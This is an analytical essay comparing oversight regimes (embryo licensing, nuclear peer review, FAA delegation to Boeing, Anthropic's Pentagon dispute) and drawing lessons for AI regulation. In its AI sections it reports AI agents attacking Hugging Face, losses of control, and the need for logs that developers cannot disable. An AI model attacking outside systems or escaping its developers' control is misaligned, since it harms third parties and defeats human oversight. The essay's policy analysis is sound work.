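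The minutes and inspection report in HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016) record that two inspectors visited the laboratory on 20 October. They examined the storage records, how donors gave consent, and the procedures for stopping an embryo's growth in time. One incubator, in a room shared with other research groups, had no lock, and Niakan agreed not to use it until it had one.

The bigger problem the inspectors found was that no research ethics committee had approved the gene editing. The ethics committee had told Niakan to get her HFEA licence first, while the HFEA expected her to have ethics approval before it gave her one. After several discussions, the ethics committee agreed to look at the application.

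Two outside scientists also reviewed the plan and criticised it. One would not support it because of doubts that Niakan could get enough normal embryos at the right stage. The other asked whether the design kept the number of embryos to a minimum, and suggested a different way of silencing genes. Niakan replied to both in writing and was still sending clarifications the day before the decision.

The licence committee met on 14 January 2016. It had four members, with a geneticist, Andy Greenfield, in the chair and a bishop, Lee Rayfield, as his deputy. They had to answer several questions that the law sets:

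- Did the research need human embryos? They decided that it did, because mouse embryos develop differently and lack some of the genes' products at the same stage.
- Was it necessary or desirable for a purpose the act allows? They accepted three, which were knowledge of embryo development, treatment of infertility and treatment of serious disease.
- Would it involve anything the act forbids, such as placing an edited embryo in a woman? It would not.
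- Were Niakan and her premises suitable? They were.

The committee held that the doubts about the supply of embryos concerned whether the experiment would succeed, and were no reason to refuse a licence. It did compare CRISPR with the suggested alternative, and thought CRISPR more promising.

The HFEA committee renewed the licence for three years, but barred any gene editing until an ethics committee had approved it. It also asked to see the project's yearly data and any further application. A health minister later told Flello (2016), a member of Parliament, that the law does not require ethics approval, although the HFEA's guidance does.

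The HFEA announced the decision on 1 February, roughly five months after Niakan had applied. Medical Xpress' *Britain allows first genetic modification of embryos* (2016) reported that the decision raised fears of "designer babies". One approval doesn't show how often the HFEA refuses applications. But the HFEA published the minutes and the inspection report, so anyone who disagreed could read the reasons, including the criticism.

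### Funding conditions and licences compared

| | NIH funding rules | British embryo licences |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Institutions that receive the money | Everyone in the country |
| Time to create | 16 months from Asilomar to the guidelines | Six years from the Warnock report to the act |
| Who can change them | NIH's director, after public notice | The HFEA for its guidance, Parliament for the 14-day limit |
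| Main penalty | Loss of funding | Prison |
| Role of the public | Some lay members, public meetings | Lay majority, published decisions |

Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, but a privately funded laboratory may do the same research in most American states. The US rule is stricter than Britain's for scientists with federal grants but hardly applies to other scientists.

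Funding rules are quicker to write and correct than statutes. NIH republished its guidelines with lighter requirements three times in the 18 months to July 1981. The statutory 14-day limit did not change between 1990 and Niakan's application. But a new government can also discard funding rules easily, as universities discovered in May 2025, whereas scientists and the public can rely on a statutory limit for decades.

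The evidence on public trust is weaker. In both Cambridge and Britain, politicians who might have banned the research accepted it once outsiders had a say in how it was done. Alfred Vellucci, who had led the opposition in Cambridge, voted for the ordinance. This suggests that involving lay people makes research more acceptable, though in both places the fear may have faded partly because nothing went wrong.

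Institutions bear most of the cost. Under the 2026 pathogen policy, any institution that receives federal life-science money must set up a review committee of at least five experts and train its researchers every year, so a small college may spend nearly as much as a large university. Licensing takes more work per applicant, since Niakan's single project required two inspectors, two reviewers and a four-person committee. Britain can manage this because few laboratories do such research.

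### What an AI laboratory could borrow

Funding conditions would suit a nonprofit such as LawZero but would have little effect on the frontier developers. Losing federal grants for five years would close many university laboratories, whereas OpenAI can raise money from investors. To cover such companies, a rule has to apply to the activity itself, whoever funds it, as Britain's does and as several proposals to license AI development would.

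Some of these oversight methods could transfer easily to AI. Anthropic has already modelled its safety levels on those for biology laboratories. A "person responsible" would have been useful at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company had not settled who could stop a hacking test or approve its restart. The HFEA's practice of approving risky work in stages would also suit such tests. Under Niakan's plan, each step began only after results from the previous one. A regulator could similarly require a developer to show that its agents had stayed inside a small test before it ran a large one.

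Public records would be even cheaper. NIH's draft would have institutions publish even minor accidents, whereas OpenAI had not published most of the losses of control it admitted to California. Some AI incidents reveal security flaws that attackers could use, so a developer would need time to fix them before publishing. Adding an outside member to the committee that reviews dangerous tests would cost almost nothing, but one person among colleagues who know far more could easily become a formality. In Cambridge, by contrast, residents had a hundred hours to learn the subject and a city committee supporting them.

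AI research is harder to inspect than embryo research. Niakan's team thawed 367 embryos over three years, about one every three days, and labelled each one it used. An inspector could check the records against what was in the freezer. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, more than anyone could check by hand. An AI inspector would need automatic logs and software to read them, and someone would have to check that the developer had not switched off the logs. Developers can also copy a model in minutes, which nobody can do with an embryo.

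AI also has no obvious equivalent of the 14-day limit on embryo research. Training compute is as easy to count as days, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to how dangerous a model is. A model's dangerous abilities are more relevant but much harder to measure.

AI also advances faster. A five-month review was tolerable for a project that had been running for ten years. But OpenAI went from its first model rated High for hacking to its first rated Critical in about seven months of 2026, so a three-year licence for "a model like this one" would have been out of date within months. An AI licence would have to expire whenever the model's abilities changed.

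NIH could relax its rules because evidence of safety accumulated. The K-12 bacteria it exempted in 1981 were essentially the same organism that had worried scientists in 1975, so each uneventful year was a reason to worry less. A year without accidents from one AI model is much weaker evidence that its successor is safe, because the successor may be able to do things the earlier model could not. An AI regulator that started strict, as the Asilomar conference advised, might therefore wait much longer for good grounds to relax its rules.

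## Oversight shared with industry in nuclear power and aircraft certification

Britain's embryo regulator could inspect Kathy Niakan's laboratory with two people. Nuclear plants and new airliners are far more complicated, and their American regulators leave part of the checking to industry. Nuclear power became much safer under this arrangement, but in aviation it failed to catch a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

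### What the utilities built after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the cooling water. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier without serious harm, but nobody had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. According to Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* (1986), a presidential commission concluded that obeying government rules was not enough and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards.

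Zack Pate ran the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 to oversee their own plants. INPO has no legal powers. Every two years or so, it sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to each plant to watch people work for a couple of weeks. The team reports to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but the chief executives learn one another's at an annual meeting, and none of them wants the worst rating.

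The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can fine a plant or shut it down. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that INPO's checks are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A former NRC official added that the commission had in effect delegated to INPO some of its authority over the training of operators and maintenance staff.

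Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Membership is voluntary, but insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney, a blogger hostile to the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

### Why competitors' mistakes mattered

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main study of INPO, draws on well over a hundred interviews and describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. The utilities cooperated because they believed that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant, hence the title. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan later had roughly this effect in Germany, which closed all its reactors.

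The utilities also had a direct financial reason. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to a limit. If there were 100 reactors and an accident cost $10 billion more than that insurance covered, each owner would owe $100 million per reactor, including owners who did nothing wrong.

Because the owner of the damaged reactor pays only $100 million of the $10 billion, it has less reason to avoid the accident than if it paid the full amount. But sharing the cost also gives the owners of the other 99 reactors a reason to watch it, and INPO gives them a way to do so.

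It also helped that most American utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so a company in Georgia could teach one in Illinois to run a reactor better without losing customers.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's weakness became obvious at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and described the problems as longstanding, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

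On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty and that their supervisors had tolerated it. INPO had identified the decline at least 27 months earlier, but its criticism had not been enough to make the company fix it.

After the shutdown, the company needed permission to restart. In early 1988 Pate wrote to the company's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The chairman and the president left that year, and the reactors restarted in 1989.

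This episode is often taken to show that peer pressure needs a regulator behind it, which seems right. Embarrassment did little until the company was losing money every day. But the NRC was also slow to act, since its own inspector had seen an operator dozing about two years earlier. INPO was better at finding the problem, but only the NRC could force the company to deal with it.

Secrecy probably made things worse, because shareholders and neighbours might have demanded changes if they had read the 1984 evaluation at the time. But plant staff are likely to be more honest with evaluators who will not publish what they hear. Keeping INPO's evaluations confidential makes more sense if someone with legal power reads the bad ones and acts on them quickly.

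### How much credit INPO deserves

In 2010, James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. An automatic shutdown means the safety system is working, but frequent ones are a sign of failing equipment or human error.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there is no group of non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Jeff Place, an INPO executive with reason to claim more for INPO, said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' teams deserve most of the credit, with INPO, the industry's insurer and others playing a part.

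The best evidence Camacho cites for INPO's own effect is a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible because INPO spread methods that plants had already tried.

Safety also saved utilities money. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so seven a year would cost a plant about $70 million. Utilities therefore had a strong commercial reason to adopt much of what INPO recommended, and the improvement is not evidence that peer pressure can make companies accept safety measures that lose money.

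The absence of a serious accident is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Industry testimony to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2009) stressed that radiation from a US commercial plant had not injured any member of the public in over 50 years. But that period includes Three Mile Island and the decades before INPO existed. According to POGO, a watchdog group, an NRC commissioner said in 1985 that the commission put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50%. None happened, but by that estimate there was about a 50% chance of avoiding one even if safety had not improved.

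POGO also collected complaints from within the NRC that the agency was giving in to the industry. In 1987 one official asked, "Who the hell is regulating who?" So INPO may have done well in spite of a weak regulator, or the regulator may have been stronger than its critics thought. Peach Bottom offers some support for both views.

### The companies that have not joined

Nine developers, many of them start-ups with Silicon Valley founders, are taking part in a government programme to build advanced reactors quickly. Camacho found that only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year.

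Some of their reasons are fair. INPO developed around large conventional reactors, and several of the companies have only designs. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. But a company that has never run a plant has not seen INPO save it money, so it is more likely to regard INPO as needless bureaucracy.

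The NRC is planning fewer inspections, and Nieh has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That is reasonable for experienced utilities that let INPO inspect them, but a newcomer outside INPO would get less oversight from both INPO and the NRC. The NRC's praise for INPO deserves a little caution, since a regulator that has to cut inspections needs someone else to do them well.

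### How Boeing's staff act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new type of airliner. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA has to decide whether it does. In practice, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do most of the FAA's share of this work. At Boeing, these employees are called authorised representatives, and they test and inspect parts of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

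When the FAA widened this authority, it set up an office to audit Boeing's work, according to AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification*. The new system also reduced the FAA's role in choosing the representatives.

The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is harsher than in the other official investigations, but it quotes many internal documents. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

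Delegation has serious arguments in its favour. Manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death while flying more than 10 million flights a year. Anyone who blames delegation for the 737 MAX crashes has to explain why it coincided with such good results for so long.

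### How the MAX's software got through

Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus when it developed the 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

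Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, which would have cost its customers money. Anything that looked like a major new system threatened that goal. These are the main events in the committee's account:

| Date | At Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing never shared the result, and no rule required it to |
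| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, and an authorised representative approved | The FAA received papers on MCAS, some of which did call it new |
| 30 March 2016, 8:00 a.m. | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds | The official who dealt with the pilots' manual did not know |
| 30 March 2016, 11:16 a.m. | Boeing's chief technical pilot asked to remove MCAS from the manual | The same official agreed |
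| During 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| 8 March 2017 | | The FAA certified the aircraft |

The motive is explicit in the minutes of the 2013 meeting. If Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." The committee could not establish whether the two events of 30 March 2016 were coordinated, or whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

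On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The same thing had happened on the previous day's flight, and an extra pilot in the cockpit had worked out how to switch off the motor that MCAS was using. That flight's captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

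Other people made mistakes too. A repair firm in Florida had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and a mechanic had fitted it the day before the crash. But faulty sensors are an ordinary hazard and should not cause an aircraft to crash. Federal guidance was based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, but Boeing had a test of its own in which one pilot took more than ten.

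### Ignorance or capture?

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An earlier report from the same office found that Boeing had not sent certification documents to the FAA on its changes to MCAS, including a large increase in the system's power to lower the plane's nose (AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020)).

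The House committee blames regulatory capture. It cites cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA staff survey, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% thought it would not address safety concerns.

This is good evidence that the FAA had a capture problem. It explains less about MCAS, because the officials who might have objected did not know about the redesign or the simulator test, so there were no expert objections to overrule. In this case the FAA's ignorance probably did more harm than its sympathy for Boeing, although a more suspicious regulator would have asked more questions.

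The FAA also had few people to oversee Boeing. In 2019 its Boeing office had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. The office oversaw 1,500 authorised representatives, about 62 for each engineer. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the office had grown to only 47 employees by the 2021 audit.

The representatives were not free to fill the gap either. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. According to World of Aviation's report on the 2021 audit, some engineers worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

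In February 2017, a month before the MAX was approved, unions representing FAA staff warned that it "contradicts human nature" to assume a company facing large financial incentives will always judge itself correctly. They also doubted that audits after approval would find what the original checks had missed.

### A new law, and four missing bolts

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the FAA a say in who can act as an authorised representative, and forbids companies to interfere with these representatives' work. These provisions closely match the failures over MCAS, especially the simulator result that Boeing had no duty to share.

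In a separate investigation, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet, leaving eight people with minor injuries. A door plug is a panel that fills the space for an exit the airline does not need. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* attributes the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight. Workers had removed the plug to do repairs and had not properly replaced the bolts that held it. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains that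 the workers also left no record of opening the plug, so nobody inspected the work afterwards.

Delegation does not fully explain this failure, because in 2019 the FAA had taken back from Boeing the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. But a government inspector at the end of the production line can do little when the bolts are behind a panel and the paperwork does not exist. The NTSB says the FAA should have noticed that Boeing was repeatedly breaking its own rules for recording removed parts. The FAA's audits failed to identify this pattern and make Boeing fix it.

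The FAA fined Boeing $3,139,319 for violations in the months around the accident, American Machinist reported. Lion Air's 2011 order for 230 aircraft was worth $22 billion, or about $96 million each, so the fine was roughly 3% of the price of one aircraft. The FAA also stopped Boeing from raising production of the MAX, which was a much better penalty because it cost Boeing revenue every month without requiring anyone to ground a safe aircraft.

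### Giving the work back

In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, and the two alternated weeks. Over eight months, quality findings were comparable in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, and from 20 July 2026 Boeing could issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA (2026)).

Alternating weeks between Boeing and the regulator is a clever way to test delegation, because it compares their judgments on similar aircraft. But Boeing knew about the comparison and might behave differently once it ends. The trial also provides little evidence about delegating design approval, the stage at which oversight of the MAX failed. An inspector can compare one 737 with the next, but a new flight-control system has no recent equivalent to compare it with.

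The FAA has renewed Boeing's wider authority to act on its behalf until 2028. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 are still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology, such as MCAS, to old designs. GAO (2026) found that the FAA's plans for assessing gaps in its staff's skills still fall short of what GAO recommended in 2021.

The FAA approved the MAX 10, the last new version of the MAX, on 20 October 2026, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The approval came nearly eight years after the first MAX crash.

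### Would it work for AI companies?

The nuclear and aviation arrangements differed in ways that matter for AI:

| | Nuclear plants | Boeing | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a failure | The owner, then all the other owners | Boeing, its customers and passengers | The developer in part, but mostly the public |
| Effect on competitors | Might close their plants too | Airbus can win orders | A small failure helps them, a disaster might not |
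| Who does the industry's checking | Staff from other companies | The company's own staff | Mostly the company's own staff |
| What the regulator can see | The plant, through its own inspectors | Mainly what Boeing and its representatives report | Mainly what the law requires or companies offer |
| Staff who can disagree | Experienced operators | A few dozen engineers | Very few outside the companies |

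Whether an accident at one AI developer hurts its rivals too depends on the size of the accident. In the example from the first section, a company that fell behind lost $70 million of business to its rival. If an accident at A also moves $70 million of business to B, and B has to spend $30 million on the new rules that follow, B still comes out $40 million ahead and has no financial reason to help A avoid the accident. If the new rules would cost B $100 million, it would lose $30 million overall and would want to know what A was doing.

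After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. One company's failure thus affected a competitor, but far less severely than the closure of every nuclear plant would affect nuclear operators. An AI catastrophe might threaten the whole AI industry in that way, but companies would have to cooperate before it happened. Until then, each ordinary failure at one company gives its competitors a chance to win customers.

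Governments could give AI developers a financial stake in one another's safety by making them insure one another, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors. The expert who suggested a jointly owned insurer for AI proposed something similar. But shared insurance would make developers safer only if they could also inspect one another, because a careless company would otherwise pass most of the cost of its accidents to the careful ones. If five developers shared costs equally, the company responsible for a $10 billion accident would pay only $2 billion.

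Mutual inspection is much harder for AI developers than for nuclear utilities. An engineer from Google who inspected OpenAI would learn things that Google could use to compete. The developers would need evaluators who work for none of them, and advice on antitrust law. These evaluators could share information about dangerous incidents and ways to detect them without revealing how to train a better model, though the line between the two will not always be clear.

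OpenAI's embedded assessors, from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, are a promising start. Unlike Boeing's representatives, they do not work for the company they are checking. But they are there at OpenAI's invitation, and nobody has to act on what they find. If they find problems comparable to those in the 1984 Peach Bottom evaluation, a public body should hear about it within days and have the power to stop the work.

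Boeing redesigned MCAS after explaining it to the FAA, which is another reason for an AI licence to expire when the model's abilities change. Boeing also had its most important alarming test result for six years before the first crash, so an AI developer should have to hand over such results even if nobody asks for them.

Neither rule helps if the regulator cannot understand what it receives. Even after decades of overseeing aircraft, the FAA had too few engineers to question Boeing. An AI regulator would have to compete with developers for a small group of experts and pay them accordingly. Borrowing staff from the industry, as INPO does, is quicker, but a researcher who expects to return to OpenAI next year may be reluctant to halt its biggest release. It would be safer for borrowed staff to provide expertise and for permanent staff, who are not due to return to a developer, to make the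 decision.

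## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the risks of state control

The FAA had too few experts to restrain Boeing, but a government with enough power over a company can also use that power for purposes other than safety. This is probably the strongest objection to giving public bodies a role in AI laboratories. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the blacklisting was legal.

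### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, apparently without complaint. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision.

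These limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude, and it had no technical means of stopping them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

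### From a deadline to a blacklist

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

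Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month transition. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even work unrelated to defence.

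Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The email makes it hard to believe that Michael considered Anthropic a saboteur.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had reason to choose a high figure, but even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the value of the whole $200 million agreement. A company that refuses a customer's terms can normally expect to lose that customer's business, but the blacklist multiplied the loss. The penalty described in the first section gave developers a reason to take precautions, whereas the government used this one to make a developer drop them. OpenAI, a direct competitor, announced its own deal with the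 Pentagon within hours.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon argues that the head of a software company should not be able to forbid a lawful use of AI, because in a democracy voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

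Michael gave some practical grounds for this fear. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit, which no commander would want to do in a battle. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that, according to press reports, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

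Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions, but argues that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a purpose the product cannot safely serve, just as a crane maker may refuse to certify a crane for twice its tested load. The argument is strong for autonomous weapons, where the question is largely whether Claude is reliable enough. It is weaker for surveillance, because Anthropic also objected that the law allows too much. Most people would rather have legislators decide how much surveillance to allow, although Congress has not settled the question and a company need not help with surveillance in the meantime.

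The democratic argument therefore gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed it could. But the argument does not justify making, for example, a contractor that maintains military housing stop using Claude for its payroll.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days later. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation challenged there. In its order, published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms had prompted Hegseth's decision. They were also reluctant to manage military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights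 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The final rulings went opposite ways:

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
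| Why Hegseth acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| No hearing beforehand | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Lawful, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The case before it depended on the word "manipulate", which the 2018 act lists after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

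That reading is broad enough to cover a mapping company that sells the army 500 licences and blocks the 501st user, because the company is also controlling its product to decline a function. Hegseth would still have to find a national security risk, but the court was willing to defer to him on that. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on similar grounds. She thought the act was about deceptive, subversive conduct, and warned that the next AI supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

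Michael had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the government later backed away from this because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. The majority's better argument is that the Pentagon will want new versions of Claude, and Anthropic, which trains them, could build its own views into one in ways that are hard to detect. The same is true of every other developer, however, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also tests each version before using it, and Lin found nothing in its files to explain why those tests were not enough.

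The two courts do disagree about motive. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment. When Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January, the Pentagon kept negotiating, and it acted only when the talks failed. Lin emphasised Michael's memo, which said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

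Both accounts are probably partly right. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its systems, and anger at the publicity helps explain why the government went much further. Lin was reviewing all of the government's actions, including the president's order and the ban on doing business with contractors, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

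### Where the dispute stands

After Lin's August ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The D.C. Circuit has since upheld the designation under the 2018 act. However, Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on those systems, but the wider bans are unlawful unless a higher court reverses Lin's ruling.

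On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

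### Testing by invitation

While the Defense Department was blacklisting Anthropic, other agencies wanted to work with it. In April the company briefed several agencies on Claude Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use the model.

The government's main civilian tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It checks models for abilities that could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to major models before and after release. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent,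 a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

This work is useful, and developers have a commercial reason to accept it because it gives them expert help with flaws that could embarrass them. But no statute requires them to submit a model. The presidential order of June 2026 kept testing voluntary and ruled out treating it as a basis for mandatory licensing. A president can instruct agencies to offer tests, but generally needs a statute to make a private company take one. Under the order, an unfavourable result does not by itself stop a release.

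In practice, companies may be less free to decline, as the delays to Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 that summer suggest. A company that has seen the government blacklist a competitor may also hesitate to turn down an invitation.

CAISI is at least separate from the Pentagon, which reduces a conflict of interest. An official who wants a powerful hacking tool for the military is a poor judge of whether that tool is safe to release, and might be tempted to delay the public version while keeping access to it. CAISI and the Pentagon still answer to the same president.

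### A request to pause research

In early December 2026 the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg. The agency reportedly wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

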